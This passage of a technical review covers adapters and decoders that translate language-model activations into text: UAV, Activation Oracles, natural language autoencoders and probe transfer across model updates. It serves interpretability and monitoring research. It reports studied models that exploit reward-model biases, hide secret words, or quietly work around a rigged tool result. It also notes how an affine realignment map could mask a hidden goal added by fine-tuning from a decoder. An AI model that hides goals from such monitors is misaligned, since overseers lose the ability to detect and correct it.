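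They conclude that the number of dimensions is the cause, but they didn't vary it directly, and the quality of the labels could also be the cause. Feature labels are noisy. For example, 51 features share one Goodfire label about completing a code snippet. When a label has little to do with its vector, the only way to predict it is to memorise it. Training a full matrix on features chosen to lie in about 200 dimensions, with their original labels, would distinguish the two explanations.

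The best map also depends on the amount of data. On Gemma-2-9B, with an autoencoder of 16,000 features, the scalar affine map had the lowest validation loss, and every increase in rank raised it. With 131,000 features, the map with a rank-64 term was best, as on Llama.

A scalar affine adapter may be too simple for topic vectors. Its recall@1 was 46.9% on Gemma-2-9B, against 81.3% for a full matrix, and 8.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, against 52.6%. The adapter's strong result on Llama is evidently due in part to how Llama's activations happen to line up with the model's input space.

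Full-rank adapters also improve as the model grows. On the web page for their work, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give results for four Qwen-2.5 models. The correct topic was among the top 100 search results for 74.4% of topics with the 7-billion-parameter model and 84.8% with the 72-billion one. To allow for the larger model's wider knowledge, they also asked each model directly to describe the topic without naming it. The score for these descriptions rose only from 93.4% to 97.7%, so the gap between the two scores narrowed from 19 points to 13. Wider models have larger adapters, which might explain part of the improvement, but the adapter score also rose from 77.2% to 81.4% between the 14-billion and 32-billion models, which have the same width.

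### What carries over to other vectors

An adapter is most useful if it works on vectors unlike those in its training set. Pepper and colleagues tested each adapter on all three datasets, with six attempts per vector. The table gives the hit rate for features and recall@1 for topics.

| Training data | Adapter | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained insertion | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
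| Llama Scope | Scalar affine | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama Scope | Scalar affine + low-rank | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Goodfire | Scalar affine | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Goodfire | Scalar affine + low-rank | 43.6% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia | Scalar affine | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Wikipedia | Full-rank | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |

In every case, the simpler adapter did better on the datasets it wasn't trained on. The full-rank Wikipedia adapter did worse than untrained insertion on both sets of features. It presumably learned a good map for the 200 or so dimensions that topics occupy and an arbitrary one for the rest.

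The pattern is weaker on Gemma. Among the adapters trained on Wikipedia, scalar affine plus low-rank did best on features, at 26.1%, followed by scalar affine at 17.1% and the full matrix at 16.5%. All three scored below untrained insertion, which reached 28.5%. A simple adapter is a reasonable default, but it isn't guaranteed to transfer.

The low-rank term lowered the loss on Llama Scope but did not raise the hit rate, even there. The loss measures how closely an adapter reproduces the reference label, including any vague wording, while the hit rate measures whether its descriptions are specific enough to produce texts that activate the feature. An adapter can achieve a higher hit rate than the labels it was trained on. On Goodfire features, the original labels plus five paraphrases reached 56.1%, and the scalar affine adapter reached 59.2%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the labels reached 60.4%, and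 an adapter with a low-rank term reached 69.7%. This is probably because errors in individual labels partly cancel out when the adapter fits one simple rule to thousands of them.

Labels are not the only way to train a full matrix. Meng and colleagues ran ordinary text through two Gemma models and fitted an affine map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, by minimising the squared error. This map never sees a label, so it can't pick up the labels' style. Its bias also has no effect on the result. Meng and colleagues want to map a feature direction v, which is a change in an activation, and the bias cancels out of any change:

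A(h + v) − A(h) = W(h + v) + b − Wh − b = Wv

With such a map, a decoder for the 27-billion-parameter model explained the 1-billion model's features slightly better than the 1-billion model's own decoder did, with 18.2% agreement with reference labels against 17.6%. It explained the 4-billion model's features worse than that model's own decoder did, with 32.8% agreement against 37.6%.

Pre-training the map on paired activations can also help when training on labels follows. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama to describe features of the 8-billion-parameter one, with a linear map between the two widths. They scored descriptions of new features by their similarity to reference labels. They also tested descriptions of ordinary activations, which they hadn't trained on, by how well they predicted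 where in a text the vector was active. When the map started from random values, the scores were 63.9 out of 100 on the first test and 12.6 on the second. After pre-training the map on paired activations, they were 74.1 and 33.8.

The comparison puts the random start at a slight disadvantage, since training applied only low-rank updates to the map and much of it must have stayed random. Still, the gap is much larger on ordinary activations than on features, which suggests that a map learned from features alone can depend heavily on what features look like. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues also label each new vector by copying the label of the most similar training feature. This lookup scored 58.5 on features and 38.9 on ordinary activations. The decoder with a pre-trained map scored higher than the lookup on features but lower on ordinary activations.

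### Reading an unspoken intermediate step

Features and topic vectors each represent roughly one concept, but an ordinary activation represents several things at once. To test whether their adapters could handle such activations, Pepper and colleagues used questions that require two steps. For "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato, the bridge entity that links the book to the city. They sampled 500 questions for which the model could identify the bridge entity and could answer immediately.

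For each question, they took activations from 32 layers and 20 token positions and generated ten descriptions of each activation. A question counts as a success if any of the resulting 6,400 descriptions contains the bridge entity's name. The scalar affine adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded on 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% for untrained insertion. Linear probes, one for each layer, reached 85.6% when pooled across layers and positions.

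Pooling many descriptions makes these figures higher than a single description would give. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of containing the name, 6,400 descriptions would include it at least once for 99.8% of questions. On the questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in 4.26% of all descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without. The adapter made the name about eleven times as frequent, but a user who read one description at random would still rarely see it. At the best single layer, the adapter succeeded on 73.0% of questions and the probes on 67.0%.

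Some positions are far more informative than average. The web page by Pepper and colleagues includes a question about the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. At layer 6, just after the word "Poems", nine of ten descriptions named Pablo Neruda. At a marker just before the model's answer, all ten named him at every layer from 14 to 26.

These results don't prove that the target model used the author's name to reach its answer. The decoder is the same model and can name the book's author, so it might write "Neruda" from an activation that encodes only the title. The Wikipedia labels may encourage this, because Claude's instructions allowed it to identify people by their works, as in "the author of Die Lorelei". A useful control would mention the same book in a sentence that doesn't require the author, such as a question about its page count. If "Neruda" appeared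 just as often, the test would be measuring recognition of the title.

The training data also affects the decoder's output. A scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope features found only 66.4% of the bridge entities. Many of its descriptions named the current input word, which many of those features represent.

### Adapters compared with a fine-tuned decoder

Pepper and colleagues also trained decoders like Activation Oracles, using rank-4 LoRA and the same data. On Wikipedia topics, recall@1 was 81.6% for LoRA and 82.9% for a frozen decoder with a full-rank adapter. On Goodfire features, the hit rate was 62.3% for LoRA and 59.2% for a scalar affine adapter. An adapter can therefore match a lightly fine-tuned decoder at labelling vectors. The comparison doesn't cover answering varied questions about an activation, which is the main purpose of Activation Oracles.

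The two approaches can also be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a learned affine map in front of the trained decoder of a natural language autoencoder and saw "a small performance improvement", though the experiment was informal and they give no figures. A small effect is unsurprising, because the bias has to make a frozen decoder write the right sort of answer, while a trained decoder can learn to do this through its own weights.

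### Whether a small adapter has less room to invent

Pepper and colleagues argue that a scalar affine adapter has fewer ways to go wrong than a fine-tuned decoder, because it can't learn patterns that depend on the input. As a statement about the adapter, this is right. For any two activations,

f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

so training can't teach the adapter to attach a particular false description to a particular direction. Any such association must already exist in the frozen model. The argument doesn't extend to adapters in general, as the full matrix has nearly 17 million parameters. A rank-4 LoRA on every linear layer of the same Llama model would have about 10.5 million.

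A scalar affine adapter is as simple as a linear probe, but it lacks a probe's protection against invented details. Its output goes into a frozen decoder, which is a language model with billions of parameters. The decoder generates the description and can draw on anything it learned about the world in training.

In the zero-vector test, the decoder received no activation but still described one particular composer. Every training vector in the Wikipedia set has a definite topic, so the bias only had to elicit definite answers. Adding vectors with no clear content, labelled as such, might train it to elicit more cautious ones.

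A description can also name the right subject but get details wrong. For one held-out topic, the Pepper and colleagues web page shows the output "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". American forces attacked a Japanese base there in 1944, but historians usually consider the Battle of Leyte Gulf, in the Philippines, the largest naval battle. The description would probably still count as correct under Recall@1, since the name alone is enough to find the topic.

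No one has yet compared how often the two kinds of decoder produce false or unsupported details. A test could train a scalar affine adapter and a LoRA decoder on the same labels, give both of them real activations, random vectors and zeros, and count such details in each set of descriptions. For now, the case for the small adapter is that it can't memorise false associations and leaves the decoder's weights unchanged, though the decoder can still add details that the activation doesn't support.

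## Adapters that produce several soft tokens and connect different models

The adapters that Pepper and colleagues compared turn one activation into one vector of the same width. They don't work with a decoder of a different width, and they give the decoder only one position to read from. UAV, the system in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, removes both limits. By default, its target model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, and its decoder is Qwen3-4B, whose embeddings contain 2,560. The adapter converts one activation from layer 27 of Llama into 64 soft tokens of the decoder's width. The decoder receives these tokens along with a question.

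### From one vector to 64 soft tokens

The UAV researchers tested two designs. The simpler one is an MLP. It normalises the activation (LN), expands it, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and then computes all the soft tokens with one large matrix:

u = GELU(W₁ · LN(h) + b₁)  (5,120 numbers)

y = W₂u + b₂  (64 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers)

Z = y, cut into 64 rows of 2,560

Without the nonlinear step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one. Some versions add a bottleneck, an extra layer that compresses u to between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers before the last step. The paper's formula sets the width of u at twice that of the activation, or 8,192, but its parameter counts fit a width of 5,120, twice that of the decoder. Each soft token has its own block of W₂, so without a bottleneck every additional token adds about 13 million weights.

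The second design is a Q-Former. In BLIP-2 a Q-Former selects information from 257 image vectors, but here there is only one vector, so the adapter first has to create something to select from. A matrix expands the activation into eight context slots:

C = LN(W_c h + b_c, cut into 8 rows)  (8 × 2,560)

The adapter also holds 64 learned query vectors, Q, which are the same for every activation. In each of two blocks, the queries take information from the slots through attention, and a feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each query separately:

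A = softmax((QW_q)(CW_k)ᵀ / √320)  (64 × 8)

Q ← Q + A(CW_v)W_o

Q ← Q + FFN(Q)

These lines show one of eight attention heads and leave out the normalisation inside the blocks. Each row of A contains eight weights that add up to 1 and set how much a query takes from each slot. One query could learn to collect names and another dates, although the design doesn't require it. After the second block, the normalised queries become the soft tokens. The whole adapter has about 241 million parameters, and each additional soft token adds only 2,560.

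### Why several tokens might help

The adapter computes every soft token from h, so 64 tokens cannot contain more information about the text than h does. They can only make the information easier for the decoder to use.

Using several soft tokens may preserve more of the activation. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 2,560 loses at least 1,536 dimensions, whereas a map to two soft tokens, which together have 5,120 numbers, need not lose any. Two tokens are enough for this, so it isn't a reason to use 64. Several tokens may also receive more of the decoder's attention. If the decoder spread its attention evenly over the soft tokens and a 20-token question, one soft token would receive about 5% of it and 64 would together receive 76%.

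A decoder has learned from text in which a name, a date and a place occupy different positions. If one vector holds all three, the decoder has to separate them in its own layers, but an adapter with several outputs can separate them beforehand. The best number of tokens would then depend on how many separate items the decoder has to produce.

Results on text inversion fit this last idea. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained adapters to recover a whole passage from the activation of its last token, with a frozen decoder in most experiments. Their adapter is an MLP with a shortcut:

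zᵢ = LN(W_s h + gᵢmᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the MLP's output for soft token i and gᵢ is a learned number that controls its strength. Each soft token is therefore the same activation, resized by W_s if the widths differ, plus its own correction. On passages of 16 tokens, recovery improved as the number of soft tokens rose from 1 to 16, then worsened at 32. Making the MLP's hidden layer 16 times wider changed little.

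### How much the architecture matters

The UAV researchers compared architectures after training the decoders to answer questions about passages of up to 64 tokens. The table gives the validation loss, where lower is better, and the BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer.

| Adapter | Soft tokens | Adapter parameters | LoRA parameters | Validation loss | BERTScore |
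|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, bottleneck 1,024 | 64 | 195M | 132M | 1.6798 | 0.345 |
| MLP, bottleneck 2,048 | 64 | 367M | 132M | 1.6818 | 0.352 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 64 | 540M | 132M | 1.6880 | 0.350 |
| MLP, no bottleneck | 64 | 860M | 132M | 1.6738 | 0.353 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 8 | 100M | 132M | 1.6833 | 0.354 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 16 | 163M | 132M | 1.6921 | 0.352 |
| MLP, bottleneck 3,072 | 128 | 1,044M | 132M | 1.7407 | 0.341 |
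| Q-Former, 1 block, 8 slots | 64 | 163M | 33M | 1.6818 | 0.351 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 8 slots | 64 | 399M | 33M | 1.6863 | 0.352 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 16 slots | 64 | 483M | 33M | 1.6755 | 0.357 |
| Q-Former, 2 blocks, 8 slots | 64 | 241M | 132M | 1.6388 | 0.369 |

(A note in the paper describes the runs with 8, 16 and 128 tokens as having no bottleneck, but their parameter counts fit a bottleneck of 3,072.)

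Apart from the 128-token run, the MLP losses differ by at most 0.018, which changes the typical probability of a correct token by less than 2%. These differences are too small for a user reading the answers to notice, but they are probably not random, since five repeats of the second training stage on about half the data had a standard deviation of only 0.0012.

The UAV researchers recommend setting the number of soft tokens close to the maximum input length. Their results hardly support this, because 8 tokens gave a slightly lower loss than 64 with less than a fifth of the adapter parameters. The contrast with Rep2Text may come from the task, since answering a question requires only a few facts, while reproducing a passage requires every word. UAV also trains its decoder, which may learn to separate several pieces of information held in one token. The poor result at 128 tokens could equally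 come from the difficulty of training a billion-parameter adapter. A Q-Former would test this better because its size barely depends on the number of tokens, but the UAV comparison doesn't vary the Q-Former's token count.

The best loss, 1.6388, came from a Q-Former with a larger LoRA on the decoder. The researchers conclude that, once the adapter has aligned the activation with the decoder, adapting the decoder matters more than enlarging the adapter. This is plausible, but the winning run also differed from the other Q-Formers in depth and in the adapter's learning rate. The MLP runs also used the larger LoRA and did no better than Q-Formers with the smaller one, but in most of them the LoRA's learning rate was a tenth of the winning run's rate. A fair comparison would give both designs the same LoRA and learning rates.

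Comparisons with decoders without a trained adapter also suggest that the adapter's design has a limited effect. The UAV researchers retrained Activation Oracles and LatentQA on the UAV data and scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer. When Llama-3.1-8B decoded its own activations, UAV scored 0.286, LatentQA 0.285 and Activation Oracles 0.273. The gaps were larger for Qwen3-4B, where the scores were 0.254, 0.235 and 0.198, respectively.

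A decoder can also receive more information without including it in the text it writes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a small target model trained so that its activations clearly encoded which of 64 common words had occurred recently. A redesigned reader received six soft tokens from an MLP adapter, and an extra training signal encouraged it to represent those words. A linear readout of the reader's state just before it began writing scored 0.79–0.81, but only 56–63% of the words it stated were correct, no improvement on the best earlier readers.

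### Two training stages and adapter-only transfer

In the first stage of UAV's training, the decoder is frozen and the adapter learns to make it reproduce the source text from an activation, in response to the fixed prompt "What does this representation encode?" This stage uses about 469,000 short texts, including encyclopaedia entries, news, scientific abstracts and user requests. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder learn together to answer about 951,000 questions on such texts. Skipping the first stage made the answers worse, even when the second stage used all the questions.

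To add another target model, the researchers can freeze the decoder and its LoRA and train only a new adapter. They call this adapter-only transfer. It works to the extent that the LoRA has learned to answer questions from soft tokens in general, rather than to read one particular model.

Transfer came close to full training in both directions. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, ROUGE-L on Qwen's own activations was 0.254 after full training and 0.260 with a LoRA carried over from Llama. On Llama's activations, it was 0.274 after full training and 0.257 with a LoRA carried over from Qwen. LoRA size may explain why transfer beat full training only in the first case. The paper's appendix lists an older recipe for the original Qwen run, with a LoRA of rank 16 instead of 64. If the comparison uses that run, the larger LoRA scored higher both times.

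Adapter-only transfer still requires a new 241-million-parameter adapter for each layer of each target model. A shared decoder reduces compute mainly because it is smaller. The software stores the target's activations in advance, so the target doesn't have to stay in memory during training. Using a 4-billion-parameter decoder, instead of having a 12-billion-parameter model decode its own activations, reduced an epoch from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours in the first stage and from 26.5 to 11.6 in the second. Validation loss rose from 1.600 to 1.659, but this only roughly indicates the drop in quality because the two decoders tokenize text differently.

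### What the adapter and the LoRA each contribute

UAV tests the contributions of the adapter and the LoRA separately. With the soft tokens removed and the LoRA kept, a fully trained decoder still did much better than an untrained one on questions about topic, tone or sentiment, which a model can often answer plausibly from the question and the usual form of the answers. It did much worse than the full system on specific facts and summaries. With the first-stage adapter and no LoRA, the decoder did only modestly better than the untrained one. The adapter therefore supplies most of the information about the particular text, and the LoRA lets the decoder turn that information into answers.

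This test may exaggerate the adapter's share, because a decoder trained with soft tokens may behave oddly without them. Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner control for text inversion by training a separate system on activations paired with unrelated passages. The mismatched system had a ROUGE-L of 0.076, compared with 0.474 for correct pairs. When they asked for the words of the correct passage in reverse order, which a language model would rarely produce by habit, the score was still 0.410. Nearly all the overlap in these experiments therefore depends on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar mismatch with summaries to calibrate the injection scale.

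The LoRA also contributes less to inversion. Adding one raised ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, by only 0.03, and some of that gain may have come from the run's 960,000 extra training examples. A frozen language model can already write an encyclopaedia sentence once the soft tokens indicate what it should contain, but answering a question from soft tokens is less like what it was trained to do. In a UAV experiment, a decoder trained without factual questions had a BERTScore of 0.143 on them, while one that started from the same first-stage adapter and also trained on factual questions reached 0.361. The adapter had already learned to help reproduce whole texts, so the first decoder probably scored lower largely because it hadn't learned to use the information in the soft tokens to answer questions.

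The recovered information is often approximate. Given one activation from a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards, a Rep2Text system produced a list for the 80th, with the right award category but the wrong number of films. Word recovery also falls as one activation has to represent more text. When Llama-3.1-8B decoded its own activations, ROUGE-1 was 0.62 for 8-token passages and 0.36 for 64-token ones, while a language model's rating of how well the reconstruction preserved the topic fell only from 0.93 to 0.82.

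UAV has the same weakness. Two language models rated samples of 50 answers per task on a scale of 0 to 5. On factual questions, 64–70% of answers scored at least 3 for staying on topic, but only 24–30% scored that high for accurate detail. In one case, the source reported that Syria had withdrawn some of its security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the decoder's answer was that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. Word-overlap metrics give such an answer partial credit because it mentions Lebanon and security forces.

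### Decoder size and reading another model

In self-decoding, a copy of the target model reads the activations, and in cross-decoding a different model does. UAV's results suggest that a trained adapter removes most of the advantage self-decoding might have from a decoder that already uses the target's internal format.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, self-decoding beat cross-decoding by Qwen3-4B by 0.012 in ROUGE-L, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.022. For Gemma-3-4B as the target, the difference was 0.004, and the interval included zero. The Llama comparison also favours self-decoding because Llama is twice the size of the Qwen decoder. Larger Qwen decoders on the same activations allow a fairer one:

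| Decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.9172 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6388 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5634 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.5050 | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-decoding) | not comparable | 0.286 | 0.379 |

At similar model sizes, the two kinds of decoding differ by 0.003 in ROUGE-L and 0.011 in BERTScore. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scores higher than Llama on Llama's own activations. The paper's table shows Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-4B on three of the four text measures, although its discussion describes Qwen3-8B as worse on all of them.

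Larger decoders may extract more from the soft tokens, but they also predict text better without any activation, which lowers the loss and improves their guesses. Training a decoder of each size on mismatched activations would show how much of the improvement with size comes from guessing.

Zhao and colleagues found that larger frozen decoders did little better than smaller ones. On activations from Mistral-7B, Llama decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters both scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1, while Qwen decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51. They conclude that a decoder's family matters more than its size. However, they tested only two families, with different training settings for each, and the scores of the smallest and largest decoders differed by only 0.01. Their results are compatible with those for UAV, where the worst decoder had 0.6 billion parameters,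 fewer than any they tested.

The target model also affects the score, but a larger target isn't always easier to read. When Qwen3-4B read four different targets, its ROUGE-L was highest for the largest, Yi-1.5-34B (0.299), but it was slightly higher for Llama-3.1-8B (0.274) than for Gemma-3-12B (0.269).

Whether the gap between self-decoding and cross-decoding is small also depends on the evaluation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, whose AVPO method reuses UAV's Q-Former adapter, a language-model judge scored UAV 0.492 when Llama decoded its own activations and 0.439 when Qwen3-4B decoded them. After AVPO's preference training, the Qwen decoder scored slightly higher than the Llama decoder.

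### The failure between Llama and Ministral

Li and colleagues obtained a very different result when they used the LatentQA method to train Ministral-8B to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about the currency of a country named in the input, accuracy was 0.79 when Llama read its own activations and 0.00 when Ministral read them. Accuracy also fell from 0.84 to 0.20 on questions about athletes' sports and from 0.67 to 0.05 on questions about the companies behind products.

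Ministral answered 85% of the currency questions when given the input as text, and a Ministral decoder trained on Ministral's own activations answered 77%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either. The cross-model test used only layer 15, and Llama reading its own layer 15 scored 0.78, close to the 0.79 average over layers 1 to 15.

The most likely explanation is the lack of an adapter. Llama and Ministral activations have the same width, so the software can insert one model's activations into the other unchanged, and Li and colleagues describe no separate adapter for this decoder. Fine-tuning therefore had to train the decoder both to interpret another model's activations and to answer questions. UAV uses a large adapter for the first task and trains it on hundreds of thousands of texts before introducing any questions. When Kielian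 and colleagues transplanted Qwen embeddings into Gemma, the transplant likewise worked only with a fitted linear map.

Li and colleagues fit an affine map for Patchscopes, which doesn't train the decoder, and accuracy on currencies was 0.13. But Llama scored only 0.09 in the same test when reading its own activations, so the result is weak evidence about the map's quality.

UAV's tests are also easier. The questions are about information in the source text, the test passages come from the same sources as the training data, and the scoring gives partial credit. Li and colleagues asked for facts that the input doesn't state, used a kind of question absent from training, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected word. UAV might therefore do much worse on their questions than its own scores suggest. Repeating the currency test on Ministral with a UAV adapter would show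 how much of the failure the adapter can correct.

### When the target model keeps changing

Anything built to read a model can gradually lose accuracy as the model continues to train. Dingeto trained linear probes on small language models, then kept the probes fixed while the models continued training. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy was close to chance. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random starting points.

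The information was still there in a different form. Much as Meng and colleagues did between two Gemma models, Dingeto used about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations from the two versions to fit an affine map from the new format to the old one:

h(old) ≈ W · h(new) + b

With this map, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases, six of which involved models with different starting points. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. Corrections recovered almost none of it at rank 1 or 4 and nearly all of it at ranks of 16 to 64.

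The pattern also holds for larger models that developers update after release. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal information and other safety-relevant properties, then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one) by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for fine-tuning with LoRA. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least. In separate repair tests, realignment without labels fixed all 111 cases that needed it.

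Dingeto argues that adapters should be able to transfer readers between models because the models' formats differ by an affine map. UAV's results are consistent with this, but the probe experiments compare versions of one architecture trained on the same data. Llama and Qwen differ in both architecture and training data, and UAV connects them with a nonlinear adapter. Repairing a probe also doesn't show that a text decoder would recover equally well, because a description may depend on many directions in the activation, while a probe uses only one.

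If an affine map is enough, a developer could update a text decoder cheaply by placing the map in front of the existing adapter f:

z = f(W · h(new) + b)

This could be risky for someone who wants to know what an update changed. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, perhaps because the model now always pursues a hidden goal. The best-fitting map then has W equal to the identity and b = −c, which removes the change exactly, so the decoder describes the model as it was before the update.

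## Which layers and token positions the decoder is given

A language model produces one activation per layer for each token, so Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, produces 36,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens. A decoder receives only a few of them. The researcher chooses one or more layers and how many token positions to include. Adding layers gives the decoder activations from other stages of processing at the same point in the text, whereas other points in the text require more positions.

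### Which layer to read

Activation Oracles can read activations from several depths, one layer at a time. Karvonen and colleagues drew their training activations equally from three layers, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth, and stated the layer number in the prompt. On yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it is in English, the oracles also did well at 33% and 66% depth, which were not used in training. They did much worse at 0% and 10%. Activations that early may hold less of the relevant information, but they are also the least like the training activations, and the test doesn't show which of these explains the drop.

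The choice of layer mattered more when Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle can extract secrets from models. Reading at 75% depth instead of 50% lowered accuracy on all three kinds of secret. Bauer and colleagues later compared layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best results at layer 22, or 62% depth. On AObench, their set of eleven tests where 0 means chance, layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the halfway point. That improvement is small compared with the original oracle recipe's score of 0.244.

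A decoder trained on the layer that works best on average can still miss a particular concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never used these terms, although they often mentioned individual biases. An investigator using only the later layer could have learned what the model tended to do, but not that reward-model bias connected those habits.

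The test used only nine prompts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew where to look because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias at that depth. Someone investigating an unfamiliar problem would not have this information.

The layer may also affect whether a researcher can confirm a description by changing the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a couplet that the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description, converted the edited description back into an activation, and replaced the original activation with it. This consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. It did not consistently change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLA was trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The layer is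 only one possible explanation, because the models also differ.

### Reading several layers together

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured what a decoder misses when it reads only one layer. Their baseline natural language autoencoder (NLA) was trained only on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, and they then gave it activations from other layers. For six models trained to hint at a secret word, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. They also added a vector for a chosen concept to the model's activations at layer 12. The NLA mentioned that concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

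They therefore trained a multilayer NLA that receives 28 activations from one token position t, each in its own slot in the prompt:

input = (h₈(t), h₉(t), …, h₃₅(t))

The second half of the NLA, which rebuilds an activation from the description, still rebuilds only h₂₄(t). The multilayer version did better on the six secret-word models and on the concepts added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. Both main gains are easy to overestimate. The six models were among 20 secret-word models that Bazzani and Mossing used, and had already shown an advantage for early layers. Bazzani and Mossing also point out that an NLA with access to layer 12 would be expected to detect a vector added there.

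Giving the decoder access to a layer doesn't guarantee that its description will cover that layer. Training rewards text that helps rebuild layer 24, so the decoder can ignore information in layer 12 that doesn't help with that. Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct this by also requiring the NLA to rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, but neither of the two versions they tried showed a clear benefit. Layer 24 may still contain much of the content of earlier layers, because every layer adds to the same running sum. In that case, the extra targets would have required little new information.

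The evidence on whether Activation Oracles benefit from reading several layers is mixed. Bauer and colleagues report that reading five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, raised the AObench score by 0.05, with the largest improvement on tasks about how fine-tuning changed a model. In a conference abstract on the same project, however, they describe their multilayer results as preliminary and negative, because training loss fell but performance on later tests did not improve substantially. The two accounts differ mainly on whether a small gain counts as meaningful.

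Using five layers also makes the activation input five times as long, which slows training. Bauer and colleagues say that one layer at about 65% depth provides most of the benefit, although by their figures layer 22 provides no more than half. Adjacent layers tend to be similar, so five layers spread across the network might add more than five adjacent ones, but Bauer and colleagues didn't test this in their comparison.

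### One position or many

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but an activation still contains mainly what the model needs at that point. The answer to a researcher's question may be in a different activation.

Karvonen and colleagues compared activations from every token of a prompt with a single activation from a promising position, such as the last token of a person's name. The full sequence gave better results on every test except the one using secret-word models. For oracles trained only on questions about system prompts, accuracy on secret words was 4.4% with the full sequence and 21.6% with just the token that opens the assistant's turn. On models that conceal the user's gender, accuracy was 97.0% with the full sequence and 99.5% with the last ten tokens. Including irrelevant positions can evidently reduce a decoder's accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend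 the full sequence as a default, because an investigator who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which selection works best.

NLAs usually read one position at a time, so the user must choose which positions to describe. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token of their test transcripts. A language model judged whether each description was relevant to the threat under investigation, such as an instruction an attacker had hidden in a document. On three of the four datasets, only 1% to 30% of descriptions were judged relevant. In one of those three, positions inside the hidden instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to produce a relevant description as positions outside it.

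Torrielli and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to choose positions based on the layout of the conversation, such as who wrote a passage and where it falls. On those three datasets, describing only the 5% of positions it ranked highest achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. This may not carry over to real investigations, because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation and the classifier was trained on other transcripts from the same dataset.

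Random sampling can miss a brief signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a blackmail scenario was an evaluation by decoding the activations at 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand. Suspicion appeared less often in the resulting descriptions than in the response itself. If a signal occupies 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Sampling more tokens might not have been enough, because even the tokens next to an openly stated suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

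Describing tokens separately also preserves the order of events. In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, and a single description of the whole passage would not have shown this timing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from it that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point, rather than planned to deceive.

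When each position has its own description, a user can also check whether a claim recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims appearing at several of the last ten positions were more likely to be true. But each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. The researchers consider this impractical for longer transcripts.

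### Pooling earlier positions with attention

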